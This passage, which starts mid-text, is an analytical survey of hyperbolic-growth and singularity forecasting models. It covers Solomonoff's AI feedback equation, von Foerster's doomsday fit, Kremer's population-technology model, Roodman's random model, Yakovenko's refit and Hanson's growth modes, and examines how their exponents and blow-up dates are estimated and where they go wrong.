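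| Spending, R | Printed blow-up time | Integrated blow-up time | Time for c to double | Time for c to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 | 15.1 | 21.3 |

Sandberg repeats the printed figures. Solomonoff didn't say how he got them, but solving the equation numerically with slightly too long a time step would err in this direction, because each step uses the growth rate from its beginning and misses the acceleration within it. The discrepancy of 0.6% to 2% is trivial next to the uncertainty in R, but it suggests that the second decimal place isn't reliable.

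If the elasticity to spending were −1, cutting spending a hundredfold would lengthen the time to about 450 years, instead of the 21 years in the table. The difference arises because the human scientists in the model keep making computing cheaper whether or not anyone buys machine researchers, so a small budget buys more each year. At very low spending, each further tenfold cut adds only about 13 years, which is how long the humans alone would need to make computing ten times cheaper.

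A and R are both rates per year, so doubling both runs the model twice as fast and halves the blow-up time. Their elasticities therefore add up to −1. At R = 0.1 they are about −0.66 for A and −0.34 for R, so a small percentage change in the speed of progress in computing shifts the blow-up time about twice as much as the same percentage change in spending. In the power law, g0 is the only rate, so its elasticity is exactly −1.

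Solomonoff's main forecast used R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would cut that to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year would then put the blow-up about 11 years away. He thought infinity "a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those years. In his equation, hundredfold growth comes only about six weeks before the blow-up, so using it instead of infinity barely changes the date.

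In an afterthought he wrote that his hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. With a factor of 10, the same budget would give R = 0.01 and delay takeoff by about ten years. He also thought he had overestimated, by at least the same factor, the machine size needed to match the community, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate people can. The two corrections would roughly cancel.

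### Common mistakes

The phrase "doubles every 12 months" causes many mistakes because it can refer to the current growth rate, the actual length of the next doubling, or the length of the doubling that has just finished. For a doubling time D, the time left until the blow-up is D/(B ln 2) under the first meaning, D/(1 − 2^(−B)) under the second, and D/(2^B − 1) under the third. If B is 1 and D is 12 months, the blow-up is 17, 24 or 12 months away.

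Observed doublings are always in the past, so forecasters often need the last formula, which gives the earliest date. In the example from Li and colleagues, a forecaster who has just seen a 4.5-month doubling end has 14.5 months left, not 19. Confusing the formulas matters most when feedback is strong. With weaker feedback (B = 0.1) and a 12-month doubling, the three formulas give 173, 179 and 167 months.

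A similar error arises when the growth rate g0 is an average over the past year or two. That average is roughly the growth rate at the middle of the period, so 1/(B g0) gives the time from that midpoint, and the forecaster has to subtract the months that have passed since then.

It's also easy to leave out the factor of ln 2 when converting a doubling time to a growth rate. Li and colleagues calculate that if a doubling time of 4.5 months is entered as a growth rate of 1/4.5 a month, instead of 0.693/4.5, the predicted blow-up comes at 11.54 months instead of 16.65. Yearly percentages cause the same problem when growth is fast. A quantity that doubles in a year at a constant rate has grown by 100%, but the rate to put into the formula is 0.693. At 3% a year the correction is negligible, which may be why people used to economic data forget it.

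Comparing blow-up times from different models can also mislead. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and get a singularity within six years. The doubling times of Chan and colleagues imply 19 months. These figures could differ even if both groups agreed on B and every other constant in the software equation, because the simulation also includes feedback between research sectors and from economic output to research funding.

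## Estimating the exponent from population and world output

World population has grown about two-thousandfold since 10,000 BCE, and world output has grown far more. That range is wide enough to show how the growth rate changes with size, so forecasters often use these series to estimate the growth exponent, B. Published estimates run from about 0.5 to 1.4, depending on the series, the starting date and the fitting method. The feedback behind the population estimates broke down in the twentieth century.

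### The slope estimator

Taking logarithms of the power law's growth rate, k x^B, gives

ln(growth rate) = ln k + B ln x

so a plot of the log growth rate against log size is a straight line with slope B. Two points are enough for an estimate:

B = ln(g2/g1)/ln(x2/x1)

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) includes a table of world population and its growth rate. In 10,000 BCE there were about 4 million people, and population grew by 0.0045% a year over the next five thousand years. In 1960 there were 3.02 billion, and population grew by 2.0% a year over the next decade. The growth rate rose 448-fold while population rose 755-fold, so the exponent B is 0.92. Starting from the table's next entry, 5000 BCE, gives 0.64.

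Using more points still leaves the exponent uncertain. A line fitted to every period in which population grew, from one million BCE to the 1960s, has a slope of 0.79. Starting in 1 CE instead gives a slope of 1.25. With the 2.0% growth of the 1960s, the slopes imply a blow-up in about 2028 and 2005, respectively.

The logarithm of a growth rate is undefined when growth is zero or negative, so both lines leave out four periods, including those of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Long periods are also a problem because growth speeds up within them. If B is 1 and population doubles during a period, the average growth rate is 39% higher than the rate at the start, so an analyst who pairs the average with the starting population will overestimate k.

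### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be an exception, because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could be better at overcoming hazards. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and used least squares to fit

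N = K/τ^(1/B)

where N is population and τ is the number of years left until the blow-up. They got 0.990 ± 0.009 for the power 1/B, which makes B about 1.01, and 2026.87 ± 5.50 for the date. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

The decimal year 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the exact day was von Foerster's birthday. That day has passed, with world population a little above 8 billion.

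The table compares the fitted curve with the actual figures. Those up to 1990 come from Kremer's table, and those for 2023 come from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve: yearly growth over next decade | Actual: yearly growth over next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
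| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | – | – |
| 2023 | about 50 | 8.06 | – | – |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, which is about when the curve overtook the actual population. But the population growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to the economist David Roodman of the funder Open Philanthropy, and by the 1980s it was well below what the equation required. In 1990 the population was still larger than predicted, so comparing totals alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

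Other exponents fit nearly as well and give quite different dates. Yakovenko reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 using blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found best-fitting values of B of 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88. Yakovenko considers even the later two dates compatible with decent fits up to 2000. Lowering B by 23% therefore delays the blow-up by 20 years, from 2030 to 2050. The delay would be only about nine years if the growth rate were held fixed, but each refit also changes the growth rate in 2000, to 2.9%, 2.5% and 2.3% a year. All three rates are higher than the 1968 peak, so none of the curves describes growth in 2000 correctly.

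This trade-off makes the tiny error of ±0.009 that von Foerster and colleagues gave for their exponent hard to believe. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that they chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted a straight line to the logarithms. If so, the error covers only the uncertainty that remains once the date is fixed, and leaves out most of the total.

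They also calculated that the same method would have predicted the date to within 300 years in Charlemagne's time, 110 in Elizabeth I's and 30 in Napoleon's. These errors are between about an eighth and a quarter of the time then left before the date, so much of the apparent improvement comes from being closer to it.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that growth rises with population. Kremer derived this relationship from two older ideas in economics: technology limits how many people the land can support, and more people produce more inventions.

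Suppose output is A p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until income per person drops to some fixed level, ȳ. Setting the two equal gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

so the growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. The quantity 1−α is the share of output that goes to landowners. If it is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

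Next, suppose everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea costs no more to invent when more people use it, so technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of potential inventors. Call it g p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two parts together,

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] p²

which is the power law with B = 1.

Kremer also let research depend on population and existing technology in a more general way. In terms of lambda and beta, his result is

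B = lambda − (1−α) beta

The extra factor makes Kremer's loop harder to stop than the one in the AI models, where B is lambda − beta, because a small gain in technology supports a larger gain in population. If lambda is 1 and each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, beta is 1. B is then zero in the AI equation but two thirds in Kremer's with a land share of a third.

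A historical estimate of B therefore doesn't determine lambda or beta. To separate them, Kremer also assumed that technology improves by 2% a year in modern countries where population grows by 1%. With B at 1 and a land share of a third, this gives a lambda of 1.2 and a beta of 0.6. A different figure for modern growth would change both.

### Kremer's test

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. He found that each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point a year faster. If technology had improved at a rate independent of population, growth would show no relation to population size. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The slope was similar in two of the three other data sets he tried and about 50% larger in the third, which had only five observations.

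He then let the exponent vary. Because he fitted growth rates without taking their logarithms, he could keep the periods when population stagnated or fell. The last column of the table gives 1/(B g0), counted from 1965, with g0 set to the 2.0% growth rate of the 1960s.

| Last period included | Longer periods get more weight | B (standard error) | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | yes | 1.03 (0.08) | 2013 |
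| 1960–1970 | yes | 1.22 (0.11) | 2006 |
| 1980–1990 | no | 1.43 (0.12) | 2000 |
| 1960–1970 | no | 0.91 (0.10) | 2020 |

Leaving out two of the 37 periods raises B by 0.19 with one weighting and lowers it by 0.52 with the other. Both shifts are much larger than the standard errors. Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well.

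Kremer's evidence that more people produce more inventions is stronger than his evidence for the exponent, partly because some of it doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If he is right, the larger regions should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer put the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

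The sizes fit less well. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, 4.85 people per square kilometer, Kremer needed a rate constant of 0.0335 per billion people, more than six times the value from his regressions. He suggested several possible reasons, including an underestimate of population in 10,000 BCE and the model's simplifying assumptions. An error of that size in the rate constant would change a forecast's time to blow-up sixfold.

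### Errors in the ancient data

Kremer's figures for the period after 200 BCE rest partly on Roman and Chinese censuses. His earlier figures come from archaeology and anthropology. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas supplied most of his data for the years before 1900, half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally made up numbers.

Researchers often estimate the population in hunter-gatherer times by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population densities of modern hunter-gatherers. These estimates rise as people settle new continents, even if their technology doesn't improve, so the growth rate isn't evidence for or against Kremer's loop.

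Small errors in these numbers can substantially change the results. If 6 million people were alive in 5000 BCE instead of 5 million, growth over the preceding five thousand years would have been 0.008% a year instead of 0.0045%. The two-point estimate from 10,000 BCE to 1960 would then fall from 0.92 to 0.83, and the blow-up would come about six years later.

Random errors also tend to bias B downward. If a historian's population figure for some year is too low, growth over the next period looks faster than it was. Small populations therefore seem to grow faster than they did. Kremer pointed out that this bias works against his model, so it can't explain the positive relationship he found.

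He also argued that errors in the oldest figures hardly matter, because growth was so close to zero that even a large percentage error is tiny in absolute terms. This is a fair defense of his regressions, which use growth rates directly, but it also means that the oldest data contribute little to them. His basic slope barely changes, from 0.52 over a million years to 0.54 if he starts in 200 BCE. On a logarithmic plot, however, doubling a growth rate moves the point equally far whether the rate is 0.005% or 1%, so the least reliable centuries can influence B as much as the best documented ones.

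Estimates of world output involve further guesswork. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong 1998) takes its population figures from Kremer and has to infer income per person before 1820. One of its two methods assumes a constant relationship between income and population growth, so using the resulting series to measure how growth depends on output will partly recover that assumption. Robin Hanson fitted a series of exponentials to DeLong's data. Ben Garfinkel has criticized hyperbolic fits for relying on such uncertain early figures.

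### Roodman's random model

Roodman fitted the power law to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He thought Kremer's method treated historical accidents inconsistently, because a regression gives each period an independent error even though the effects of an accident persist in a system with feedback. A plague in one century leaves fewer people and less output in the next, which slows growth for a long time afterward. A lucky invention has the opposite effect. Chance therefore produces a lopsided spread of outcomes, with a few possible histories far ahead of the rest.

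The first two observations in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, while the last two are nine years apart. An error that makes sense for a nine-year gap can't simply be scaled up to 5,000 years, because the shocks within the longer period affect one another.

Roodman's solution was to add a random shock at every instant:

growth rate = s y^B + δ + shock

Here y is gross world product, s corresponds to k, and δ allows for steady losses such as depreciation. He used this equation to calculate the probability of each observation given the previous one, whatever the gap between them, and then chose the constants that made the whole series most likely.

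Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for the blow-up was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the fitted model, the chance of avoiding the blow-up was about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it only a possibility. Randomness had a much larger effect on the timing in simulations that began in 10,000 BCE, where one history blew up by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

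His exponent is lower than the population estimates mainly because output has grown much more than population. Both growth rates rose several hundredfold from their level in 10,000 BCE, but population grew about 750-fold by 1960, while output grew about 46,000-fold by 2019. Since B is the rise in the log of the growth rate divided by the rise in the log of size, the larger increase in output gives a smaller B. An exponent estimated from population therefore can't be used for output.

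The date of 2047 also depends on a growth rate that the world economy hasn't reached. With B at 0.55 and 28 years to go, the power law implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output had doubled since 2000, which is growth of 3.6% a year. Using that rate in 1/(B g0) puts the blow-up around 2059. Changing B by one standard error moves this date by four or five years, so the choice between trend growth and actual growth matters more than the statistical error in B.

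Roodman tested whether the model could have predicted later output by repeatedly refitting it to only the data before a given date and comparing the next observation with the simulated range. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for fitting by then included the faster growth that preceded them. All four observations since 1990 have been low in the range.

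If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with no runs of high or low values. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. His 16-year range accounts for random shocks and imprecise estimates of the constants, but it is based on the assumption that the constants have never changed, and the run of errors is evidence against that.

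### Yakovenko's refit

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found changes of this kind. His equation adds a steady growth rate to the one that rises with population:

dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/N_B)

While N is far below N_B, growth is nearly exponential, and population grows by a factor of about 2.7 every T years. Once N is far above N_B, growth is hyperbolic with B close to 1. The equation is the same, apart from its constants, as the one for computer speed in Moravec's model of people and computers.

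| Period | Form of growth | Fitted constants | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential | T = 2,800 years | no blow-up |
| 3000 BCE–1700 | Increasingly super-exponential | T = 2,800 years, N_B = 390 million | blow-up in 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | T = 593 years, N_B = 443 million | blow-up in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing | maximum of 8.23 billion | population peak in 2030 |

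On this account, the exponent rises with population. The slope of log growth against log size is N/(N + N_B), which is about 0.03 at a population of 10 million and 0.6 at 580 million, the population around 1700. A power law fitted to the whole series gives a single exponent that averages over this rise.

The switch around 1700 was mainly a change in the rate constant, which made growth at a given population about four times as fast. Yakovenko attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data and the right equation would have predicted a blow-up in 3130, eleven centuries later than the date implied by data from the next three hundred years.

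Yakovenko finds the blow-up date by plotting 1/N against time. When B is 1, the plot is a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up. After 2000 the points bend upward, away from zero. He describes the bend by adding a cutoff to the equation, which turns the blow-up into a peak. The cutoff always makes population lower than the hyperbola would, so the hyperbola has to lie above the data, which is why its blow-up date is as early as 2030. That date therefore depends partly on the form of the cutoff.

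The predicted peak seems less reliable than the fit to past data. Population in 2023 was 8.06 billion, 2% below the predicted maximum. At growth of around 1% a year, it would reach that maximum in two years, rather than the seven the curve implies. Yakovenko's curve is also nearly symmetrical around the peak, so it falls below 6 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

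Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, get a different date from similar data by making the growth rate an exponential function of population. If the mid-twentieth-century pattern had continued, population in their equation would become infinite as early as 2053. They find that the feedback from population to growth changed sign around 1970, after which growth slowed as population rose. But they fit each period separately, so the equation doesn't explain or predict the change.

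### How the demographic slowdown broke the loop

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." The 1960 paper did discuss this, proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism that would hold families to just above two children, though it expected one to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the 2026 date and was drawing attention to such limits. The fitted equation still had no term for them.

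Kremer's model explains why the feedback loop between population and technology would break down without an outside cause. In the simple version, population adjusts instantly whenever technology improves, so income per person never rises. But real populations can grow only so fast, so as technology improved more quickly, population fell behind and income per person began to rise. Extra income increases population growth at low incomes, because fewer people die, but reduces it at high incomes, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. Worldwide births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

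The full loop runs from people to ideas, from ideas to output, and from output back to people, and only the last link failed. Population kept growing, and so did the number of potential inventors, but extra output no longer sped up that growth. If beta is above 0, so that ideas get harder to find, Kremer's model then settles into exponential growth, with technology improving at lambda/beta times the growth rate of population. This exponential growth lasts only as long as population keeps growing.

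Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820, which looks like such a steady state. Roodman doubts that it is one, because American population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year over the same period without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. He thinks the steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration or a step on the way to slower growth.

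### How AI could restore it

In economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, people can invest output in machines and skills, but labor and technology grow at fixed rates that output doesn't affect, which keeps growth steady. Roodman showed that if output can increase every input, including labor and technology, steady growth becomes almost impossible. The economy either blows up or decays, and under plausible assumptions it usually blows up.

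He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, so output rises ninefold to 36. The growth rate rises because higher output allows more investment in all four inputs.

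In a rich country today, labor is the input that doesn't grow when output does. A company with twice the revenue can hire researchers away from other employers, but its spending doesn't create more people. AI systems that could do research would remove this limit, because a company could add researchers by buying chips and electricity. More output would again mean more researchers, and their ideas would raise output further. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

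The argument depends on how completely AI can replace human researchers. If every project still needs some human work that AI can't do, the supply of people limits research, however many AI systems a company can afford. Even if AI can do all the work, its exponent may not match the historical one. Kremer's B depends on land's share of output, which has no obvious counterpart in software, and Roodman's describes a whole economy in which population, capital and technology grew together. Ege Erdil nevertheless used Roodman's exponent in the Metaculus essay's forecast of AI takeoff.

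## Testing hyperbolic growth against Hanson's models

Roodman's model predicted too little growth for the nineteenth century and too much after 1990, as one would expect if growth had jumped to a faster rate and then stayed there. The economist Robin Hanson describes all of human history as a few long periods of exponential growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted both exponentials and a hyperbola to the same 54 estimates of world output, and the exponentials fit much better.

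### The hyperbolic fit

The estimates run from 2 million BCE to 2000 CE. Most come from DeLong, though Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones that draw on genetic evidence. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials.

These percentages are probably errors in the logarithm of output, because the series includes stagnant centuries that no smooth curve could follow to within 2%. If so, at the output level of 1500, a 10% error means being off by a factor of about seven in output itself, and a 1.8% error means being off by about 40%.

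Hanson gives no equation or fitted constants for his hyperbola, so it is unclear whether he fixed B at 1 or let it vary, as in the general power law that Roodman attributes to von Foerster and colleagues. Hanson's series grows about 50-million-fold, but a hyperbola with B fixed at 1 and a blow-up in 2004 would grow only about 500,000-fold between 2 million BCE and 2000. A B of 0.74 would match both ends. If Hanson fixed B at 1, part of the 10% error comes from the wrong exponent and is not evidence against hyperbolic growth in general. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* fitted a similar curve to world output from 1 to 1973 CE, using a B of 0.5, and put the blow-up in July 2005.

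Hanson did write down a growth equation of his own a year later, in a mailing-list message about Moravec's equations. Hanson (1999) complained that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research" and offered a more standard form:

dY/dt = F1^a1 × F2^a2 × F3^a3 × ...

Y is output, and each F is the amount of one factor, such as capital, technology or population. Each power is below 1, so adding more of a single factor brings diminishing returns. Increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns if the powers add up to more than 1. If every factor grows in proportion to output, the equation becomes the power law, with B equal to the sum of the powers minus 1. For example, three factors with powers of 0.5 give a B of 0.5. If one of them, say population, stops responding to output, the powers of the other two add up to 1 and growth becomes exponential. Hanson gave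 no values for the powers, so the equation gives the condition for a blow-up but doesn't predict one.

### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson's preferred model has three economic modes, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings it added | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | about 16 (brain size) | – |
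| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 | 140 times |

The date of 2020 for industry looks like a mistake, but it follows from how Hanson joined the modes. He used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which combines an old mode x and a new mode y into

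(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a simple sum. A higher a makes the switch sharper because the new mode replaces the old one, while a lower a makes it more gradual because the two modes complement each other. Hanson's fit put a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and at 0.094 for the change to industry. With a this low, industry can raise output hundreds of times over before its term overtakes farming's.

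The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. The new mode's weight takes about 6.3/a of that mode's doubling times to rise from 10% to 90%. That is fewer than three doublings for farming but 67 for industry, or more than four centuries, so in 2020 the economy should have been halfway from farming's growth rate to industry's 11% a year.

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data up to 1900. His constants also imply forecasts for the years after 2000, when his data ended.

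| Curve | Free constants | Output growth forecast for 1900–2000 | Output growth forecast for 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 2, or 3 if B can vary | – | infinite by 2004 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 8 | 35-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Three modes joined by CES | 8 | 22-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Actual | – | 37-fold | 2.0-fold |

The three-mode model fits the full series slightly better than the sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.7%, but it made the worse forecast both times. The comparison after 2000 is a little unfair to both models because DeLong multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods. Spread evenly over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year and would raise the actual figure for 2000–2019 to about 2.3%. The sum of four exponentials comes close to this adjusted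 figure, while the three-mode model still predicts too much growth.

Growth in leading economies also looks more like a steady mode than a hyperbola. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, output per person in these economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

To predict the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by one of the ratios in the table of modes. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

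The precision is misleading, because the same method gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years for the sum of four exponentials, which has an extra mode between farming and industry. An economy that doubled every four years would be growing fast by today's standards but still be recognizable, while one that doubled every two weeks probably would not be.

The estimate is also very sensitive to industry's own doubling time, T. If the next speed-up matches the last one, the new doubling time is T²/909 years. T is squared because a larger T means both a slower starting point and a smaller past speed-up. World output took 19 years to double after 2000. If 19 years is industry's true doubling time, output in the next mode would double every 21 weeks instead of every 2.3 weeks.

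The date depends on what we assume the modes have in common. Hanson tried assuming that each mode adds a similar number of doublings to total output and, separately, that each mode's own term doubles a similar number of times while it dominates.

| What stays similar | Comparison | Sum of four exponentials | Three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings added to output | Past economic modes | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 1976, 1996 |
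| Doublings added to output | Brain growth | 2162 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode's own term | Past economic modes | – | 2067, 2075 |
| Doublings of the mode's own term | Brain growth | – | 2120 |

Three of these dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. The rest span 130 years, and the latest date for each model depends on treating brain size as comparable to economic output. Refitting the three-mode model to data up to 1900 moved industry's start from 2020 to about 2060, though its doubling time barely changed. A shift of the same size would move the 2067 and 2075 dates into the 22nd century. Hanson concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rates.

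Hanson's main forecast changed as he revised the work. In June 1998, he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000, he expected it within a century, with a doubling time of perhaps two weeks. The abstract of another version puts the doubling time at "days, not years".

Hanson stopped at one more mode because he found an infinite series of them unreasonable. Roodman observes that continuing the pattern would produce a singularity. If each mode multiplies output by about 300 and the next grows 150 times as fast, the growth rate rises with output roughly as it would under a power law with B at about 0.9. The first new mode would last about four months, the one after that less than a day, and the singularity would follow almost at once. The two models therefore differ less in whether growth can accelerate again than in what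 happens between accelerations.

### The 1998 investment model

In a separate model, Hanson asked what would have to happen to saving and investment for growth to become extremely fast. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used three relationships, given here for his standard assumption about risk:

m = p + g

m = iA

g + n = sA

In the first equation, investors demand a return m equal to their discount rate p, about 3% a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per person, g. In the second, A is the total return on an investment and i is the share that goes to the investor, since other people often benefit as well, for example by copying a new technology. In the third, total growth, including population growth n, equals the return A times the share of capital, s, that goes into making more capital.

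Combining them gives

total growth = S(p − n)/(1 − S), where S = s/i

Hanson labels this expression as growth per person in his appendix, but it matches his figures only as total growth. With his 1995 figures of 2.0% growth per person and 1.4% population growth, S is 68% and total growth is 3.4% a year. If S rose to 90% with everything else the same, total growth would be 14% a year, and at 95% it would be 30%. As S approaches 100%, growth increases without limit.

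Hanson estimated that S was 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. A straight line through the later figures reaches 100% around 2150. If S follows that line, the growth rate near the end is about eight divided by the number of years left. A power law with B at about 0.12 gives the same pattern, but here growth accelerates because S is assumed to rise over time, not because the economy gets larger.

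The blow-up comes when s reaches the investor's share, i, so its date depends on a value nobody has measured. Hanson somewhat arbitrarily set i at 50%, which puts s at 34% in 1995, rising by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. At that pace, s would reach i around 2055 if i fell to 40%, and around 2255 if i rose to 60%. If investments harmed other people on balance, i would be above 100% and s could never reach it.

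Another problem with calling this a trend in savings is that Hanson calculated S from growth rates and the discount rate, as (g + n)/(p + g), rather than measuring it. A discount rate of 2% instead of 3% would move the date to about 2060, and 4% would move it to about 2245. The same formula gives an S of about 65% for 2000–2019, slightly below the 1995 figure, whereas the trend required about 71%.

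### Garfinkel's criticism

Choosing between a hyperbola and a series of jumps depends heavily on growth before the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He examined the evidence for the period before the Industrial Revolution, including archeological data that he believed economists had not previously analyzed, and found very little support for the claim.

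Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thought a one-off transition explained this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-grounded data, if anything, counted slightly against the hyperbolic claim. He also found that Kremer's model might not predict hyperbolic growth if one of its main constants were estimated from more recent data.

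Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the essay, agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE could erase the apparent acceleration after that date. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 0.037% a year before 1 CE to 0.061% after it. If the population in 1 CE was really 255 million, 1.5 times Kremer's figure, growth would have fallen from 0.042% to 0.034%.

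Christiano still favored continuous acceleration. A series of three exponentials has more free constants, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but he thought it fit the relatively good data since 1500 terribly. He also thought discarding the doubtful figures would remove some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth between 1 CE and 1500 was slower than a hyperbola would predict.

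Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B is 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 would fail a test of strict proportionality but still implies a blow-up. Garfinkel accepted the point. However, the early data are too poor to distinguish a B of 1 from a one-off jump, so they can't establish a B of 0.55 either.

Roodman's other objection was that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had specified a statistical model. With an unrestricted error term, any curve fits any data, even a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A proper comparison has to specify how the errors behave and then calculate how probable the data are under each curve. One basic check is whether the errors look independent or the curve runs too high or too low for long stretches. Hanson's exponentials do poorly on this check, since their main errors, he reports, are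 fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman's model also has runs of errors, and he conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

Additive growth is a third possible shape. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage, and that the amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between steps, the growth rate falls as productivity rises, which corresponds to a B of −1. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that a Bayesian comparison selects additive over exponential growth even when additive growth starts with low prior odds. Neither result rules out another step, but a forecaster who assumed smooth acceleration would wrongly expect the growth rate to rise between steps.

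### Warning time

Under a power law, rising growth rates would give plenty of warning of the blow-up. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the world economy would be growing by 10% a year when the blow-up was 18 years away and by 30% a year when it was six years away. In Hanson's investment model, growth would reach 10% a year about 70 years before the blow-up.

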